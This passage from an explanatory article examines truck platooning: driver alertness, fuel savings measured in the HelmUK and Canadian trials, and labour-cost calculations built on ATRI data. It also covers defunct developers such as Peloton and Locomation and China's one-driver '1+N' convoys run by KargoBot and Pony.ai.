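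A following driver who has to stay alert but does not steer has the most passive job. A trial on Interstate 70 in Ohio and Indiana used this arrangement, with equipment from the defence company Kratos. The lead driver controlled the speed and direction of both trucks while a professional driver sat at the wheel of the second, according to CDLLife's *Automated platooning semi trucks achieved 2,700 miles as part of I-70 project*. EASE Logistics, which ran the trucks, required 260 hours of training. The following driver mostly sees the back of a trailer, and would have too little time to react to a braking fault if the gap were as short as HelmUK's.

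Few researchers have measured how following drivers cope. In the HelmUK trial, platooning increased drivers' workload very slightly, but the following drivers still steered, so the result is weak evidence about drivers who don't. In a German trial with the truck maker MAN in 2018 and 2019, the drivers also kept their hands on the wheel, and brain recordings showed no systematic difference between platooning and ordinary truck driving.

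An American field trial was meant to fill part of this gap by studying how alert truck drivers stayed over long periods in traffic and which following distance they preferred. According to Caltrans' *Truck Platooning Early Deployment Assessment Phase 2* (2023), the federal government stopped the trial because the trucks' cruise control switched off whenever the brakes were applied, and the driver had to turn it back on. The research team and Volvo, which made the trucks, spent a year looking for a solution but didn't find one in time.

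### Fuel savings shrink on real roads

Trucks in a platoon save fuel because each one shelters the next from the wind. An earlier European project measured savings of up to 7% for the lead truck and 16% for a following truck, but this was on a test track with very short gaps and no interruptions. The North American Council for Freight Efficiency, an industry research group, estimated that a two-truck platoon would save about 4% in real traffic, averaged over both trucks.

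HelmUK measured a much smaller fuel saving. Its three trucks covered more than 12,000 miles on the M5 and M6 motorways and used 0.5% less fuel when platooning than with ordinary adaptive cruise control, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. They spent only 53.5% of their driving time in a platoon, mainly because of the junctions, and burned extra fuel each time they caught up to re-form it.

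| HelmUK estimate | Fuel saved across three trucks |
|---|---|
| Measured on the whole route | 0.5% |
| Modelled for a route where the platoon could stay together at every junction | 2.5% |
| Modelled for the stretches with the most platooning | 2.6% |
| Estimated for platooning without any interruption | 4.1% |

The comparison is useful to a buyer because most fleets would be choosing between platooning and cruise control at a typical gap of 1.6 seconds. It makes the savings from platooning look a little smaller, since trucks at that gap already get some shelter from the truck ahead. National Highways found that the savings were too small to interest most operators, who could save fuel in simpler ways. The lead truck saves very little fuel, so a company has little reason to lead a competitor's trucks.

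The Canadian trial tested two trucks between Calgary and Edmonton in January 2022, at temperatures down to −27°C. Jiang and Shahbakhti report that the trucks were in a platoon 60.7% of the time on average, with a range of 4% to 96% between trips. The following truck used 5.8% less fuel than the lead truck on a flat stretch, but 10.7% more on a hilly one, where it had to keep adjusting its speed to hold the gap. Each figure is an average of only five trips.

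Even the saving on flat roads is doubtful. When the two trucks drove more than a kilometre apart, the lead truck still used 8.3% more fuel than the other, so the following truck's advantage on the flat may not have come from platooning. This is plausible because the gap in the platoon was three to five seconds, or 83 to 139 metres at 100 km/h, and a truck gets little shelter from the one ahead at that distance. The trial is better evidence that platoons can run in a Canadian winter than that they save fuel there.

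### One driver for three trucks

Labour costs much more than fuel. A driver who costs $40 an hour costs 73 cents a mile at 55 mph, but the real figure is higher, because drivers also spend time in slow traffic and at loading docks. American companies spent $1.028 a mile on drivers' wages and benefits in 2025 and 48.2 cents on fuel, according to FleetOwner's *Trucking operational costs hit record $2.336 per mile, ATRI reports*. (ATRI is the American Transportation Research Institute, the trucking industry's research body.)

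If one driver leads two trucks with no one in them, the company needs a third as many drivers and saves an average of 68.5 cents per truck per mile. HelmUK estimated that uninterrupted platooning would save 4.1% of fuel, which is worth two cents a mile. The 0.5% saving it measured is worth about a quarter of a cent. ATRI's *Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026) gives the average distance per truck as 85,991 miles a year. Over that distance, the labour saving is about $59,000 a truck, compared with $1,700 for the larger fuel saving and $200 for the smaller one.

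Waiting for a partner can easily cost more than platooning saves in fuel. ATRI puts the cost of buying or leasing a truck and trailer at 40.4 cents a mile. If a truck averages 40 mph over the working day, it costs about $16 an hour and its driver about $41. Waiting 15 minutes for a partner therefore costs the company $14. With a fuel saving of two cents a mile, the truck would need to platoon for about 725 miles to recover that, which is further than an American driver can legally drive in a day at 55 mph.

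The next table adds other costs to a platoon of three trucks with one driver. The labour and fuel costs come from ATRI's data, but the assumptions about waiting, equipment, local drivers and the lead driver's extra pay are illustrative.

| Item | Effect per truck-mile |
|---|---|
| Two fewer drivers | +68.5 cents |
| 4.1% less fuel | +2.0 cents |
| Local drivers needed in the following trucks for a tenth of the distance | −6.9 cents |
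| Half an hour's wait before each 250-mile trip | −6.0 cents |
| $100,000 of equipment in each following truck, used for five years | −15.5 cents |
| 25% higher wages for the lead driver | −6.8 cents |
| Net saving | +35.3 cents |

The net saving is about 15% of the full cost of running a truck, which ATRI (2026) puts at $2.336 a mile. That would matter a great deal to general and refrigerated hauliers, whose operating margins were below 1% in 2025. Insurance now costs 10.6 cents a mile, so even if it doubled for all three trucks, the company would still save about 25 cents a mile.

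The lead driver's extra pay makes little difference to the saving because it is spread across three trucks. Even if the lead driver's wages doubled, the platoon would save about 15 cents a mile before any rise in insurance. A company could therefore afford to pay an experienced driver well, though it might not have to. The cost of the equipment is the bigger uncertainty. If it were $300,000 for each following truck, it would use up almost the whole net saving.

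None of this helps a platoon with a working driver in every truck. The operator saves no labour but still has to buy some of the same equipment, and the trucks still have to wait for one another.

### From saving fuel to saving drivers

During the 2010s, platoon developers shifted their focus from saving fuel towards saving labour. In 2015, Janssen and colleagues expected companies to start using two-truck platoons by 2020, with a driver in each truck, mainly to save fuel. They expected companies to save labour as well by removing the second driver from about 2030. But National Highways reported in 2022 that no platooning system was yet on sale.

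Scania, the Swedish truck maker, tested platoons with a driver in every truck. In 2017 it announced a project in Singapore in which one driver would lead three driverless trucks carrying containers between port terminals. Scania has since turned to automated trucks that drive on their own.

Peloton Technology, a Californian company, began with a system that linked the speed and braking of two trucks, each with a driver. In 2019 Daimler, the largest maker of heavy trucks, gave up on platooning after finding that it saved less fuel than expected, especially when trucks had to speed up to rejoin the platoon. Peloton responded that July by announcing a system with no driver in the second truck, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Peloton Announces Level 4 Driverless Truck Platooning System* (2019). Peloton ceased operations in 2021, according to Lu and colleagues.

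Locomation, a company in Pittsburgh, designed its system so that one driver could rest while the other led. The two would take turns, so the pair of trucks could keep moving for most of the day. Park (2020) reports in *Autonomous Convoy Developer Locomation Completes Initial Phase of Fleet Testing* that the company completed an eight-day trial with the haulier Wilson Logistics in August 2020, carrying 14 commercial loads between Oregon and Idaho.

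In theory, letting one driver rest while the other leads halves the driving hours needed per truck-mile. Two drivers in ordinary trucks can each cover 605 miles in 11 hours at 55 mph, or 1,210 truck-miles between them. If they took turns to lead, both trucks could travel for 22 hours and cover 2,420 truck-miles. However, drivers would probably want some pay for resting in a moving truck far from home, and paying them would reduce the company's savings.

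Locomation did not expect fully driverless trucks soon. SAE International's *Platooning* (2021) quotes a blog post in which the company called them "tantalizingly close" but said the remaining problems would take some time. Locomation planned to start selling its system in 2022, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Locomation Working with Nvidia on Human-Guided Autonomous Truck Convoys* (2020), but appears to have closed in early 2023.

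These failures don't prove that the idea was bad. Lu and colleagues also list several developers of single driverless trucks that closed in the same period, when investors were losing patience with the whole industry. But platoon companies also had their own problem, because removing the second driver required a truck that could cope by itself when a car cut in or the radio failed, which is much of what a single driverless truck must do.

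### China's "1+N" convoys

The clearest attempt to make money from the lead driver is now in China, where companies run one truck with a driver and several without, an arrangement they call "1+N". KargoBot, which grew out of the ride-hailing company DiDi, has one person lead two to six trucks, according to The Driven's *Electric trucks in China have already ditched diesel* (2026). The lead driver handles the most complicated places, such as chaotic toll booths or messy construction sites, while the other trucks follow the same path.

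Accounts differ on how much the lead driver has to do. SMM's *KargoBot allowed to conduct L4 autonomous truck platooning tests in Beijing* describes a system that forms and disbands the convoy, changes lanes and gets through toll stations automatically. Accounts that give the driver more to do could also be true if the automation handles ordinary toll stations and the driver steps in when something is unusual. The driver's work would then come in bursts, with long quiet stretches in between.

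KargoBot says that its convoys cut labour costs by up to 80% and energy use by 5% to 10%. SMM has reported a labour saving of up to 83%. These labour figures roughly match the reduction in drivers, since a convoy of five trucks with one driver needs 80% fewer drivers and a convoy of six needs 83% fewer. They appear to leave out anyone who supervises the convoy remotely or moves trucks at either end. SMM's *Shaanxi Automobile delivers 10,000th new energy heavy-duty truck to KargoBot* gives a more useful figure, a saving of 100,000 to 200,000 yuan (about $15,000 to $30,000) per truck per year when the trucks are electric.

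Pony.ai, which also runs robotaxis, has developed a "1+4" convoy with the truck maker SANY, in which one truck with a driver leads four without. *Pony.ai Announces Gen-4 Autonomous Truck Lineup* (2025), a company press release, projects that the convoy will cut the cost of freight by 29% per kilometre and raise the profit margin by 195%. The cost figure is plausible, because at American prices removing four drivers out of five would save 35% of the cost of running the trucks, and the difference could pay for some equipment.

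There is more reason to be cautious about the profit figure. Together, the two projections imply that the margin would rise from about 13% to 38% if customers kept paying the same price. But competitors with similar convoys would soon force prices down, so customers would probably get much of the benefit.

Pony.ai and KargoBot both have permission to test with nobody in the driver's seat of the following trucks. Pony.ai's permit covers an expressway linking Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei, according to SMM's *Pony.ai approved for autonomous truck platooning test*. KargoBot's covers sections of two expressways in Beijing, according to Gasgoo's *KargoBot greenlighted for truck platooning test with driverless follow vehicles in Beijing*. KargoBot's trucks had driven more than 35 million kilometres with level 4 automation by April 2026, but that total doesn't show how far they went with empty cabs.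 It is also hard to judge whether one lead driver is enough without crash figures for those kilometres.

American trials are more cautious. In June 2026, Kratos ran a two-truck convoy about 6,000 miles from Florida to North Carolina and San Diego and back, carrying equipment for NASCAR teams. Trucking Dive reports that the second truck had a safety driver on board, although the company called it driverless. The trucks travelled for about ten hours a day with stops for rest, so the trip saved neither labour nor time. It showed that the link between the trucks could work on a long route, a necessary step before anyone can leave the second cab empty.

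### How long will the lead driver be needed?

SANY says that having a person in the lead truck eases regulators' concerns and helps with unusual traffic situations, according to Electrek's *Convoy* (2026). Both reasons for keeping a driver there could weaken as the technology improves. Lu and colleagues see the convoy as a step towards full automation, because a following truck that can already drive itself could later leave the convoy and work alone. The lead driver's job would then disappear in the same way as the safety driver's.

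But companies have less financial reason to remove a lead driver than a safety driver, because several trucks share the lead driver's wage. This table uses ATRI's figure of $1.028 a mile and excludes the costs of equipment and waiting.

| Trucks in the platoon | Saved per truck-mile with one driver instead of one in each truck | Further saving from removing the lead driver |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $0.51 | $0.51 |
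| 3 | $0.69 | $0.34 |
| 5 | $0.82 | $0.21 |
| 7 | $0.88 | $0.15 |

A company that runs a convoy of five trucks with a driver only in the lead truck already saves four-fifths of what it could save on labour by removing every driver. Removing the lead driver too would save only another 21 cents per truck-mile, and the company would lose someone who can change a route, talk to the police or deal with a breakdown on the spot.

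The limit on driving hours could matter more than the wage. A convoy that stops after 11 hours leaves five expensive trucks idle for the rest of the day, unless another driver takes over. Convoys also suit only large, regular flows of freight, since several loads must leave the same place at the same time, while a truck that can safely drive alone can leave as soon as it is loaded.
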